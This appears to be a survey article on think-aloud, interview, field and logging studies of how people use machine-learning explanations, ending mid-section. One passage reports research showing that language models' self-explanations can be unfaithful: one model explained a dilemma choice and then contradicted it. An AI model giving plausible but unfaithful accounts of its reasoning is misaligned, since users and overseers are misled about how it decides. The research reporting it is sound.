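# Observing how people use machine-learning explanations: think-aloud and other qualitative studies

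## Explanations, their users and the methods for watching them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to the people who use them. For example, a bank's model may predict that an applicant will default, or a hospital's model may flag a scan, with an explanation shown beside the output. One way to find out whether the explanation helps the loan officer or radiologist is to sit with a small number of users while they work through real or realistic cases, and record what they look at, say and do. These qualitative, observational studies describe how people use explanations, but rarely estimate how much the explanations help.

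In this field, an explanation is information shown with a model's output to tell the user why the model gave that output or why the output is right. These purposes are different, but they are easy to confuse in the newest kind of explanation.

### One loan application, explained three ways

In an invented example, someone asks a bank for $12,000. The bank's model uses four inputs and estimates a 46% chance of default. This is above the bank's 30% cut-off, so the system recommends refusal. The table shows two possible explanations of that output: a column of scores, and three past applicants who received loans from the bank before it had the model.

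| | This applicant | Score (percentage points) | Past applicant A | Past applicant B | Past applicant C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of income going to debt | 41% | +17 | 39% | 44% | 40% |
| Missed payments in two years | 2 | +12 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Years in present job | 9 | −5 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Annual income | $38,000 | +2 | $41,000 | $36,000 | $37,000 |
| Model's predicted chance of default | 46% | | 44% | 51% | 38% |
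| Outcome | not yet known | | repaid | defaulted | repaid |

The column of scores is a feature-based explanation, which gives each input a number for how much it pushed the prediction up or down. SHAP, a widely used method for computing these scores, starts from a baseline, usually the model's average prediction over a set of reference cases (here 20%). It measures how much the prediction shifts when one input's value becomes known, and averages that shift over every possible order of revealing the inputs. The baseline and scores then add up to the prediction: 20 + 17 + 12 − 5 + 2 = 46. LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most weight to the copies nearest the original. Both methods produce scores that describe the model. The +17 does not mean that paying off the debt would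 make this person 17 points less likely to default, though a loan officer could easily read it that way.

Plotted together, the same scores can also give a picture of the whole model. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) gives the example of the SHAP summary plot, or "beeswarm", which plots the scores for an entire dataset and uses position and colour to show the importance, direction, size and density of the effects in a single chart.

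Applicants A, B and C make up an example-based explanation, which shows past cases similar to the present one, with the model's predictions and, often, the true outcomes. It contains no reasons, so the loan officer has to supply them. The model's cut-off would have excluded all three, yet A and C repaid. An officer might conclude that the model is too strict with people who have long service in one job. Three cases are weak evidence for that, but nothing in the column of scores suggests that the model might be wrong.

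A language model could instead write a justification saying that the applicant already spends 41% of income on debt and has missed two payments, that further borrowing would be hard to sustain, and that refusal is the prudent choice. This reads well but may have nothing to do with how the 46% was calculated. Some generated text is at least tied to a computation on the model. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used SHAP to pick the three inputs that contributed most to a prediction, then had the language model GPT-4o turn them into short prose, with instructions to supplement the SHAP result and not replace it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used stricter instructions, which required exactly one sentence, no added facts, and wording such as "The model appears to rely on".

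When a language model makes a prediction and then explains its own answer, nothing guarantees that the explanation is faithful. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's decision process, and a plausible one as one that only sounds reasonable to people. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), researchers had models edit an input so that their own decision would change. Larger models did this better. Guiding the models with rationales in the prompt was enough to make the edits smaller and closer to what humans would pick out, but less faithful to the models' own decisions. A position paper, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), adds that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input on different runs.

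Models' self-explanations do carry information about the models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether these explanations helped other models predict what the explaining model would do. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. But an explanation can also mislead badly. The same paper reports that one model explained its choice in a dilemma about swerving and pedestrians, then made a choice that contradicted the explanation when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. A participant reading such an explanation cannot tell whether it is informative or misleading, and an observer who doesn't know either will have trouble interpreting what the participant does with it.

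### Understanding, liking and acting

The loan officer might understand an explanation, might like it, and might act on it. These are separate outcomes, but researchers have often confused them, so it helps to distinguish them from the start. Researchers can test understanding by asking the officer to use the explanation, for instance to predict the model's output for a slightly different applicant. They can measure liking through ratings of satisfaction, helpfulness or trust, and can tell whether the officer acted on the explanation by looking at the decision. *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations* (Dhaliwal and Benbasat, 1996) made a similar distinction for an earlier generation of software, with separate categories for people's use of explanations, their learning, their perceptions and their judgments.

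Ratings are the easiest of these to collect and to over-interpret. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that identifies fake reviews, participants compared written explanations from a language model with plain highlighting of words. They preferred the written explanations on all six scales, with a mean of 1.33 for satisfaction, where 0 meant "about the same". Two of the scales were called "understandability" and "decision support", but these ratings record only that participants felt they understood and felt supported, so they don't show whether participants caught more fake reviews.

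*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how explanations affect people's decisions. The researchers recruited 320 people online, 40 in each of eight conditions. Each participant judged 20 cases, either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction that the researchers had obtained from GPT-4o in March 2025, and some also saw a written explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the prediction more often, both when it was correct and when it was wrong, which explains how they could make no detectable difference to accuracy. Marusich and colleagues also describe earlier work by Martens and colleagues (2025), whose participants found written versions of SHAP explanations more convincing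 than the originals in 93% of cases. The written versions also tended to greatly improve participants' understanding of the model's reasoning, but did not make them agree with the model more often.

Reliance means following the model's output in one's own decision. Overreliance is following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress that reliance is behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. A person may distrust a system and have to use it anyway. Agreement alone is also weak evidence of reliance, because the loan officer might have refused the applicant without the model. This is one reason to collect a decision both before and after the advice appears, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used some such sequence.

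None of these measurements shows how a person used what was on the screen to reach a decision. Suppose the officer sees the +17 for debt, remembers a note in the file about a car loan that ends next month, decides that the model could not have taken this into account, and approves the application. Another officer sees the same +17, takes it as confirmation of a bad feeling about the applicant, and refuses. Both are engaged in sensemaking, the process by which a person builds an account of what an output and its explanation mean. Both might give the explanation four out of five for helpfulness, so somebody would have to watch and listen to them to find out that they used it in opposite ways.

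### The methods in brief

In a think-aloud session, people say what they are thinking, either while they do a task (concurrent) or afterwards, often with a recording to prompt them (retrospective). How far such talk counts as evidence of thought depends on a theory of verbal reports, which has its own literature. In contextual inquiry, the researcher watches people do their own work, or work close to it, and asks questions as they go. In an interview, the researcher asks people what they remember and believe about using a system, with no task under way. In a controlled experiment, the researcher randomly assigns people to different versions of a system and compares what the groups do, as Marusich and colleagues did.

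A single study often combines several of these methods. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes prompts for participants who fall silent during the task, such as "What was your first impression when you saw this screen?", and separate interview questions for the end, such as whether anything about the task was difficult. Participants answer the first question with the screen still in view, while in the interview they judge the session as a whole.

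A few think-aloud sessions can reveal problems that a rating scale would miss. *Show me the evidence* (2026) used them to pilot an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking. In the first three sessions, participants often read the evidence but ignored the AI's decisions and explanations, so the experiment would have compared explanations that few participants read. The researchers added a time limit and changed the task from judging the claim to deciding whether to rely on the AI's prediction. In two further sessions, participants paid more attention to the system.

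### Where the method came from

Researchers were recording how people used computer explanations well before machine learning became the usual way to build the systems that gave them. The earlier systems were expert systems, also called knowledge-based systems, which stored knowledge as if-then rules, many of them obtained from human specialists. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, advised doctors on infections and antibiotics and could display the rules behind its advice. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) covers this history at length and reports that doctors ignored advice that came without a rationale. In a ranking of 15 desirable abilities for such systems, explaining decisions to physicians came first and never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth.

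Displaying the rules was not enough. One MYCIN rule held that if a patient has an infection and lives in the San Joaquin Valley, the infection may be fungal. The program could show that it had applied the rule, but its model of disease did not include how living there leads to a fungal infection. MYCIN's explanations accurately recorded what the program had done but often gave the user no reason to believe its conclusions, which is roughly the opposite of the defect in a language model's justification of its own answer.

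Researchers in this area first used thinking aloud to build systems. For *Human Diagnostic Reasoning by Computer* (1983), student financial analysts thought aloud while they evaluated companies, and the transcripts, known as protocols, became the basis of a computer model. *The Think Aloud Method*, a practical guide by van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg (1994), still treated building knowledge-based systems as one of the method's main uses. By then, other researchers had begun to study users. *A Comparative Study of How Experts and Novices Use a Decision Aid* (Mackay and Elam, 1992) traced how four groups of professionals, sorted by expertise, worked through a business task with a spreadsheet.

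*Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context* (Nah and Benbasat, 2004) describes FINALYZER, a financial analysis program that shows both uses of the method. Six senior analysts with 12 to 23 years of experience thought aloud as they worked on a loan application from a fictitious firm, Canacom, and their protocols supplied the program's analyses and explanations. Participants then played loan officers working on the same application. They had five years of financial statements and rated the firm from 1 to 10 on six matters, such as liquidity and quality of management. Each of the program's conclusions came with three explanations: why it mattered, how the analysis arrived at it, and how it fitted with the other conclusions. FINALYZER was a simulation prepared in advance for this one case. Seven people with accounting or finance backgrounds tried it out, and none noticed that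 it was simulated.

In the study most relevant to this subject, Mao and Benbasat (2000) had novices and experienced professionals use a knowledge-based system for financial analysis in a laboratory, and analysed the verbal protocols to find out when and why people turned to the explanations. People asked for an explanation when the output looked anomalous to them and they had trouble making sense of it. Novices and professionals differed in how much they used explanations and in what way.

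The sessions were probably those of Mao's doctoral experiment, reported in *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations* (1995). In it, 26 experienced professionals and 29 accounting students worked on a realistic financial analysis problem, each using one of two systems that held the same information. One system presented its explanations as ordinary linear text. In the other, hypertext links led to what Mao called deep explanations, the general knowledge of finance behind a term or conclusion. Computer logs recorded how many explanations participants requested, of what type and at what point. Participants also thought aloud so that Mao could find out why they wanted the explanations. The hypertext group made more accurate decisions and requested more deep explanations. They requested about 37% of these while making a judgment rather than out of general interest.

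The logs alone could not have supported the finding about anomalies. An anomaly here is a mismatch between the output and what a particular user expects, so the same line on the screen can puzzle one participant and seem routine to another. A log shows that someone clicked on "How" beside the liquidity analysis at a certain minute, but not that the person expected a weak rating and saw a strong one. Having participants talk can reveal those expectations, but the finding then depends on how the researchers interpreted what people said during a laboratory task in one field.

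Gregor and Benbasat reviewed empirical studies of explanations in expert systems in *Explanations from intelligent systems* (1999). They concluded that explanations matter to people who perceive an anomaly, want to learn, or need a specific piece of knowledge to continue with a problem, and that people don't use explanations that take too much effort to access. *Explanations from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* reports a field experiment with 41 users of a working system for personal financial planning, who used explanations more when they and the program had to solve the problem together. Arnold, Clark and colleagues later addressed the objection that too much of this research had relied on simulated systems. In *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations* (2006), they tested 64 senior and 82 junior insolvency professionals, who were more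 likely to follow the system's advice when explanations were available.

Research on explanation declined as expert systems went out of fashion, and Mueller and colleagues call the period from the early 1990s to the early 2010s an "Explainability Winter". Some studies from those years applied the think-aloud method to machine learning. In a study by Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, which Mueller and colleagues summarise, 22 college students worked in pairs with a program that had learned to sort email into folders, and talked as they tried to correct it. Bars on the screen showed how much weight each word carried, much as a feature-based explanation does today. The researchers coded the transcripts for where the pairs got stuck and what information would have helped them. Some of the students' questions were about the program, such as why more messages were going into a certain folder, while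 another, "Was our past action wrong?", was about what they had done themselves.

Mao and Benbasat's participants had to ask for an explanation, so each request showed when someone wanted one. In many current studies, the explanation appears without a request, next to the prediction or just after it. Marusich and colleagues made theirs appear word by word, partly to discourage people from skipping it. Without requests to log, researchers have to infer when an explanation mattered to someone, or whether that person read it at all, from what the person says and does in front of the screen.

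## Deciding whether an observational study suits the question

Watching people work is slow, and it is the wrong method for many questions about explanations. Suppose the bank in the loan example has to choose between showing its officers the column of scores and showing them the three past applicants. To learn which display leads to fewer bad loans, the bank needs an experiment with enough officers and cases to separate the effect of the display from luck. A think-aloud study of ten officers can't answer that question, measure the size of the effect, or estimate what share of the bank's officers misread the +17 for debt as a forecast of what paying off the debt would do.

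An observational study can show that a particular misreading of an explanation occurs. One loan officer remarking that clearing the debt would bring the applicant down to 29% is enough to show this, whereas a multiple-choice survey would catch the mistake only if its designers had thought to list it. Observation suits questions about what people look at and which lines of reasoning they use.

An observational study also helps when an experiment has produced an effect that nobody can account for. For example, Marusich and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to follow right and wrong predictions alike. People may have read the explanations and found them convincing, or they may have taken the mere presence of a paragraph as a sign that the system was competent. Watching a dozen people could show whether either happens, and might reveal a third possibility. Researchers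 would need another experiment to find out which one produces the effect.

### Choosing a design

| Design | What it records | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud session | What people say they notice and consider, case by case | Thoughts they don't voice; whether they would have looked at the explanation in silence | About an hour per person, then several minutes of coding for each minute of talk |
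| Contextual inquiry | The steps people take in their work, and their answers to questions on the spot | What they do when nobody asks; workplace pressures, if the researchers set the task | A realistic working set-up, willing specialists and a researcher at every session |
| Long field observation | Habits, deadlines, colleagues and other tools around each decision | Reasoning that nobody voices; comparisons under controlled conditions | Months of a researcher's time, and permission to be there |
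| Retrospective interview | Opinions, remembered reasons, beliefs about the system | What people forgot or never noticed; what they actually did | Often under an hour per person, and no task to build |
| Silent logging | Clicks, times and decisions, plus gaze if there is an eye tracker | The reasons for any of them | Software to build, then little for each extra person; much more with eye tracking |

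Much of the work in a think-aloud study is coding, where researchers label each stretch of talk. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, had 640 people think aloud online while they solved arithmetic puzzles. Two of the researchers coded 50 trials by hand, which took them 8 hours and 15 minutes on average, or about ten minutes for each roughly two-minute trial. At that pace, the 4,947 usable trials would have taken 816 hours. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them all in under two hours for $74, although its codes matched the human coders' somewhat less closely than the humans' codes matched each other. Talk about a puzzle with four numbers and four operations is also much easier to code than a loan officer's doubts about an applicant. Even so, coding time is becoming a weaker reason to keep studies small, but specialists' time has not become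 cheaper in the same way.

Contextual inquiry needs more preparation. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then planted six such problems in a dataset and its model. They watched 11 other data scientists explore the model with tools that displayed feature-based explanations. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their confidence in understanding the displays at 5.6 out of 7. One planted problem made predicted income jump at age 38. A participant saw the jump, couldn't account for it, and decided that it made sense because the explanation clearly showed it. From the confidence ratings alone, the researchers would have concluded that the tools were working well. They then surveyed 197 data scientists to quantify what they had seen, which they could not do with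 11 people from one company.

An interview takes less work than observation, but people can only report what they remember and believe. The cardiovascular clinicians in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) strongly supported SHAP displays. One said that the input with the highest score was the one they would have guessed, while another admitted to not knowing what a SHAP value was. These answers are useful to anyone introducing the display in a hospital, but they don't show what a clinician would do about a patient whose highest-scoring input looked wrong. Asking people to report their thoughts can also reshape the task, even if they are asked afterwards, according to *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a collection of thoughts that people reported about their conversations with AI systems.

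Logs can measure how often people do something. In the main experiment of *Show me the evidence*, the researchers logged the clicks of 208 people and found that 64% opened both evidence documents for every claim, while only three people opened none. Participants without a written explanation opened all the documents more often than the two groups who had one (83%, against 55% and 57%). The five pilot think-aloud sessions could not have produced these figures, but the click logs don't show whether people read the documents they opened.

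Eye tracking comes closer to measuring what people read, but it can lose data. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) put camera glasses on intensive-care physicians, who examined a mannequin and prescribed drug doses with advice from a fictional AI. The glasses failed to track some physicians' pupils reliably, which left 19 for analysis. These physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on something) against 704 when it was safe. Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself rather than the four explanations beside it, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference for the explanations. How useful the physicians said an explanation was did not correlate with how much they looked at it. The recordings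 show where the physicians looked, but finding out why would have required asking them.

### Plates of food: two experiments and a think-aloud study

Researchers rarely test the same explanations with several study designs, so it is hard to know how much the choice of design matters. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) did so with photographs of food in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. Each participant saw 24 plates, and the question each time was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered the same question and got six plates wrong. For half of the session it gave example-based explanations, showing four photographs of plates it treated as similar. For the other half it listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

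The first experiment used a proxy task, an artificial task that stands in for the real decision. Participants already knew how much fat was on the plate and had to predict the AI's answer. In the second experiment, participants did the actual task, judging the fat content themselves while they could see the AI's recommendation. Both experiments were online. In the think-aloud study, 11 people did the actual task in a laboratory while thinking aloud, then gave a short interview.

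| | Proxy task | Actual task | Actual task, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 183 | 102, of whom 65 saw explanations | 11 |
| Preferred the AI with examples | 62% | 37% | 8 of 11 |
| Trusted the AI with examples more | 58% | 35% | 9 of 11 |
| Correct when the AI erred, with examples | 40% | 63% | not reported |
| Correct when the AI erred, with ingredient lists | 41% | 48% | not reported |

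A team that chose its display from the proxy task would have picked the examples because people liked them, but most people doing the real task preferred the ingredient lists. The proxy task also did not reveal that the two displays differed in how well they protected people from the AI's mistakes. Ratings from the real task would have misled the team too, because people preferred and trusted the ingredient lists but were right less often with them than with the examples when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, people did about equally well with either display (78% with examples and 81% with lists). Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

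The experiments could not show why people trusted a display that served them worse, but the 11 people in the laboratory gave some possible reasons. One trusted the AI because they reasoned that if it could recognise steak, it must know more than they did about the fat in steak. But recognising steak is a different skill from knowing how fatty it is, and someone who confuses the two will accept a wrong answer that comes with a correct list. Other participants took the four similar photographs as proof that the AI had data to support it.

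People also reasoned in a different order depending on the explanation. With examples, one participant often judged the plate first and then used the AI to confirm that judgement, whereas with ingredient lists participants tended to weigh up the AI's answer before reaching their own. Participants lost little trust in the AI when its error seemed reasonable for an AI. They lost more when an error didn't fit with its other errors. For example, one participant could not see why an AI that had recognised several desserts should fail on the next. A five-point trust scale would have recorded the drop in trust but not the reason for it.

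The laboratory sessions contradicted the online result in one respect. Many participants said that the examples made errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they had examples. Some had not noticed that the plate in question differed from the four beside it, and others had noticed but thought it similar enough. Examples could plausibly fail in this way, and the idea is worth testing in an experiment, but these observations can't overturn the accuracy figures from 65 people.

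The preferences are harder to explain. The 11 participants did the actual task but answered like the people who had done the proxy task. This is unlikely to be luck, since if only 37% of people preferred examples, eight or more out of 11 would do so only about 2% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made participants think harder about the explanations. This would be reactivity, a change in behaviour caused by the method of observation. But they had no silent group in the laboratory for comparison. The 11 were also mostly graduate students in their twenties, while the online participants were paid workers on a crowdsourcing site. Either the talking or the difference in participants could explain the result. In both cases, a researcher who had run only the think-aloud study would have recommended the wrong display to anyone trying to please users.

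### Do people read explanations when nobody is watching?

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had planned to compare ways of presenting explanations, and assumed that participants would read them. Online participants looked at the records of 15 university students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and chose again. Three groups also saw a feature-based explanation, presented as highlighting, a bar chart or text, and a fourth group saw none. The analysis included 283 of the 300 people who completed the study.

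In Spillner and colleagues' study, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. The researchers don't break this figure down by group, and if it includes the 72 people who saw a suggestion with no explanation, it overstates how often people neglected explanations. One explanation also contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% didn't follow it. The researchers later decided they had hidden the instruction too well, and it was in the easiest case of the set, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice.

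Participants who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took over 20 seconds, so the quick choices weren't careless. Overall, accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it. Participants took about half as long over the final choice when the AI agreed with their first one as when it didn't. They seem to have glanced at the explanation when they had no reason to doubt the answer, which is sensible when the text could run to more than 250 words.

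Think-aloud sessions are the wrong way to find out whether people read explanations at all. Someone who would normally click past an explanation in three seconds has to say something during the session, and the explanation is an obvious thing to talk about. The researcher then records reasoning about the explanation that might never have taken place in an ordinary working day.

Spillner and colleagues first ran a pre-study in a laboratory to check that their task was neither too easy nor too hard. They report only that people solved slightly under 70% of the cases. Online participants did about as well, but this doesn't show whether being watched makes people read more, because accuracy online hardly depended on reading. Reading times from both settings would have been more useful.

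Thinking aloud doesn't always draw people's attention to the explanation. In the first pilot sessions for *Show me the evidence*, it didn't, because participants could answer from the evidence alone. Researchers can check whether it does in their own task by logging what a silent group does on the same cases. If the silent group skips the explanations and the talking group discusses them at length, the think-aloud recordings are still good evidence of how people interpret the explanations, but not of how often they use them.

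### Radiologists at work

None of these participants had a patient waiting or a hundred more cases to finish that day. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied how professionals deal with AI whose reasoning they can't see. During ten months of fieldwork in a large American teaching hospital, they spent over 500 hours observing, watched 40 radiologists diagnose more than 1,000 cases and conducted 33 interviews. The radiologists worked in three departments, one diagnosing lung cancer, one diagnosing breast cancer and one assessing children's bone age. Each department had an AI tool with good published results, but none of the tools provided explanations.

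In all three departments, the radiologists formed their own opinion and then looked at the AI's, which usually differed. Only the lung radiologists regularly took the AI's result into account in their final judgment, although a log of what the radiologists opened would have shown all three departments using their tools. When the tool marked a spot the lung radiologists hadn't expected, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan, changed the contrast and compared older scans. One radiologist examined three such marks this way, accepted two and rejected the third.

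The breast radiologists evaluated over 100 patients a day, spending less than three minutes on each on average. They glanced at the tool's marks and usually dismissed them. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said. In the bone-age department, radiologists compared a single X-ray of the child's hand with textbook images at one-year intervals, while the tool gave answers like 11 years 8 months. When they disagreed with the tool, they could only recheck the same X-ray and book, and they rarely changed their minds.

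A shorter or more controlled study probably wouldn't have found this. The radiologists had similar attitudes to AI in all three departments, so a questionnaire would probably have missed the difference, and a laboratory task would have had no queue of patients. Some of the most telling moments were also ones that researchers would be unlikely to think of staging. When the AI's results failed to load for one scan, a lung radiologist messaged the technician, then telephoned, then worked on another case while she waited. She wrote the report without the AI only when she learned that the service was down.

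The researchers also heard a lot of reasoning without asking for it, because the radiologists were training students and residents and often explained their thinking aloud. This avoids the artificial instruction to keep talking, though a radiologist who is teaching may give a tidier account than she would give herself.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons why only one department engaged with its AI tool: how far the tool could reduce the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how rich their other images were for checking its results. The three departments differed in all of these at once, so the researchers can't tell from observation which ones mattered. They also had no long-term patient outcomes, so they can't say whether the lung radiologists were right to take the AI seriously or the breast radiologists were wrong to ignore it.

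The tools gave no explanations, so the study provides no direct evidence of how radiologists would use them, but it does show what some radiologists wanted to know. Two of the bone-age radiologists disagreed with the tool and tried to work out whether it was using the wrist bones, to which they gave less weight. Technology existed to show this by mapping the areas of the X-ray that mattered most to the result, but the hospital had not installed it. Such a map might have helped in that department, but the breast radiologists would have had to find time to look at one.

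## Designing the task, the cases and the explanations

The researchers watched the radiologists do their own work, but in a think-aloud study, researchers usually have to give participants a task. They choose the task, the cases, a model that gets some of the cases wrong, and the explanations shown beside its predictions. These choices limit what researchers can learn from the recordings, even when the sessions go well.

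*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) examines why explanations so often fail to help people notice a model's mistakes. Half of the 26 participants judged people's incomes, and the other half judged people's professions. All of them thought aloud while using feature-based explanations for some cases and example-based explanations for others. The study is a good one to work through, including the choice that caused trouble, because the researchers give reasons for nearly all their choices.

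### A real task or a simplified one

The most realistic option is to give specialists tasks close to their own work. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) had professional fraud analysts review real financial transactions in an interface that imitated their usual tools, with a risk score, a bar chart of feature scores and short written reasons. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians read patient descriptions and decided on fluids and blood-pressure drugs with help from a "Sepsis AI". Such studies take up specialists' time, and the researchers have to know the work well enough to write cases that specialists find believable.

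Chen and colleagues wanted tasks that needed no special training, that people could not do well alone, and that took at most a couple of minutes per decision. They chose one task with a table of facts and one with text, to see whether their observations held for both. In the income task, participants saw nine facts about a person from 2018 US census data, such as age, occupation and weekly hours, and judged whether the person earned more than $50,000. Only people living in the United States could take part, because the task required some knowledge of American salaries. In the other task, participants read an online biography and decided whether its subject was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

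These tasks are simple, but participants made the actual decision, unlike in Buçinca and colleagues' proxy task. The tasks lack consequences, however, and paying people for right answers only partly makes up for that. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, describe their online loan task as high-stakes because each correct decision earned a bonus of £0.12, but a loan officer deciding whether to approve a real loan has more at stake.

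### Choosing explanations to compare

Both models in Chen and colleagues' study were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Random forests don't produce explanations of their predictions, so the researchers computed these separately, using LIME for the feature-based ones. In the income task, each fact about a person had a bar that pointed right if the fact pushed the prediction towards a higher income and left if it pushed the other way. In the biographies, red words supported the predicted profession and blue words counted against it. The example-based explanations showed the two most similar people or biographies in the training data, each with the model's prediction and the true answer.

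The true answers let participants see where the model had gone wrong on similar cases, but participants could also ignore the model and copy the true answer of a similar case. Chen and colleagues calculated that copying would be right 63% of the time for incomes and 60% for biographies, about as often as the model was right on the cases they used. Anyone testing example-based explanations should make this calculation before recruiting, because otherwise a good result may only mean that people learned to copy.

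### How many cases, and how many mistakes

Each participant in Chen and colleagues' study made 37 decisions. They practised on five cases with feedback, decided 16 cases alone without feedback, then decided the same 16 again with the AI, eight with each type of explanation. They thought aloud only in this last round. The whole session, including an interview, took 45 minutes on average. Cau and Spano's participants, working silently online, assessed 16 loan applications and completed several questionnaires in 18 minutes.

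Deciding how many of the model's predictions should be wrong is harder. On test data, the income model was right 80.8% of the time and the biography model 75.4%. If Chen and colleagues had drawn the income cases at random, about 18% of participants would have seen no mistakes among the eight cases with a given explanation. Without mistakes, someone who accepts every prediction gets the same score as someone who checks each one carefully. They therefore picked ten cases that the model got right and six that it got wrong, and divided them so that each type of explanation came with three mistakes. The model's accuracy on the cases people saw was 62.5%.

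They could have trained a worse model instead, but thought its mistakes and explanations would be unlike those of any system good enough to use. Spillner and colleagues did train a worse model, but only in their second round. Simple models solved their student task with over 95% accuracy, so in the first round they scripted the AI's suggestions, with 11 of 15 correct, and then wrote explanations to fit them. In the second round they used a real model and restricted its training until it was no better than the script. Scripting gives full control over the mistakes, but explanations written to fit an answer can't show how a real model's explanations look when it is wrong.

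Researchers can also select cases so that the AI's accuracy is the same for every group. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared displays that drew on different AI systems and chose the puzzles so that every group saw six correct predictions and four wrong ones.

But selecting cases can break the link between a model's mistakes and the warning signs that normally go with them. Cau and Spano used eight loan applications in their main session. The screen gave the model's accuracy as 83%, the figure from test data, but the model got three of the eight cases wrong, an accuracy of 62.5%. Participants who believed the screen had good reason to follow the model too often. The researchers also balanced the cases by how confident the model was. Two of the four high-confidence predictions were right, compared with three of the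 four low-confidence ones. Participants followed the confident predictions more often, although confidence was no guide to correctness in this set. Once the cases are final, researchers should check that the cues on the screen won't mislead participants about them.

### Who decides first

In most workplaces, the prediction is on the screen from the start. If a study copies this, researchers can't tell whether participants relied on the prediction or would have reached the same answer without it. Early advice may also influence people more than later advice. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of customer reviews had the most influence when people saw them before the reviews, and often changed nobody's opinion when they came afterwards.

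Asking participants for a decision before showing them the advice only partly reveals whether they rely on it. If a loan officer decides to refuse an applicant and then sees that the model also recommends refusal, the final refusal doesn't show whether the officer relied on the model. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts reliance only in cases where the first decision and the advice differ, which excludes many of the decisions in a session.

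People may also be slower to give up an answer once they have committed to it. Spillner and colleagues describe an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation were less likely to agree with it. In Spillner and colleagues' own study, when the AI agreed with a person's first choice, the person switched to the opposite choice in only 0.68% of cases.

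Chen and colleagues tried to get participants to make a first decision without feeling committed to it. Participants decided all 16 cases alone, then saw them again in a new order with the AI. They often didn't notice that the cases were the same, or couldn't immediately recall what they had decided. But seeing every case twice made the results harder to interpret.

### Whether people may ignore the explanation

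Chen and colleagues let participants ignore the explanations. When participants had a strong opinion and the model agreed with it, they sometimes decided without checking the explanation. In *More Isn't Always Better*, before making a final decision, participants had to pick out the features that the AI had highlighted. This requirement makes it much more likely that they read the explanation, but it means the study can't show when they would have chosen to read it.

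Layout can have a similar effect without any instruction. In the biography task, the feature-based explanation was coloured highlighting on the text, so participants could hardly read the biography without seeing it. One complained that the highlights made them "think less", and another scanned the coloured words instead of reading more. The similar biographies were separate from the text, so participants could form an opinion before looking at them. The study therefore compared two layouts as well as two types of explanation. This was less of a problem in the income task, where the scores were in a separate bar chart.

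### What a pilot must check

Chen and colleagues ran a pilot with five people to find out how many decisions people could make in 30 minutes without tiring, whether repeating the cases felt unnatural, and whether the instructions were clear.

Researchers who work with feature scores every day are likely to overlook how strange the scores look to others. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, several clinicians could not understand the axis labels and units on a SHAP chart until someone explained them. A pilot can reveal such problems before the main study, where participants would otherwise spend the first few recordings trying to understand the axis. A pilot also shows whether people use the explanations at all. *Show me the evidence* changed its task after learning this from a pilot.

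The task has to be hard enough that people sometimes need help, but easy enough that they can sometimes recognise when the model is wrong. Spillner and colleagues checked the difficulty of their task in a laboratory pre-study, but they don't seem to have tested their hidden instruction there.

The main weakness in Chen and colleagues' study was the comparison they planned. A pilot would not have caught it, because the sessions ran smoothly.

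### How people overrode the model

Two of the researchers coded the think-aloud recordings without knowing which decisions were right. They found three ways people came to override the model.

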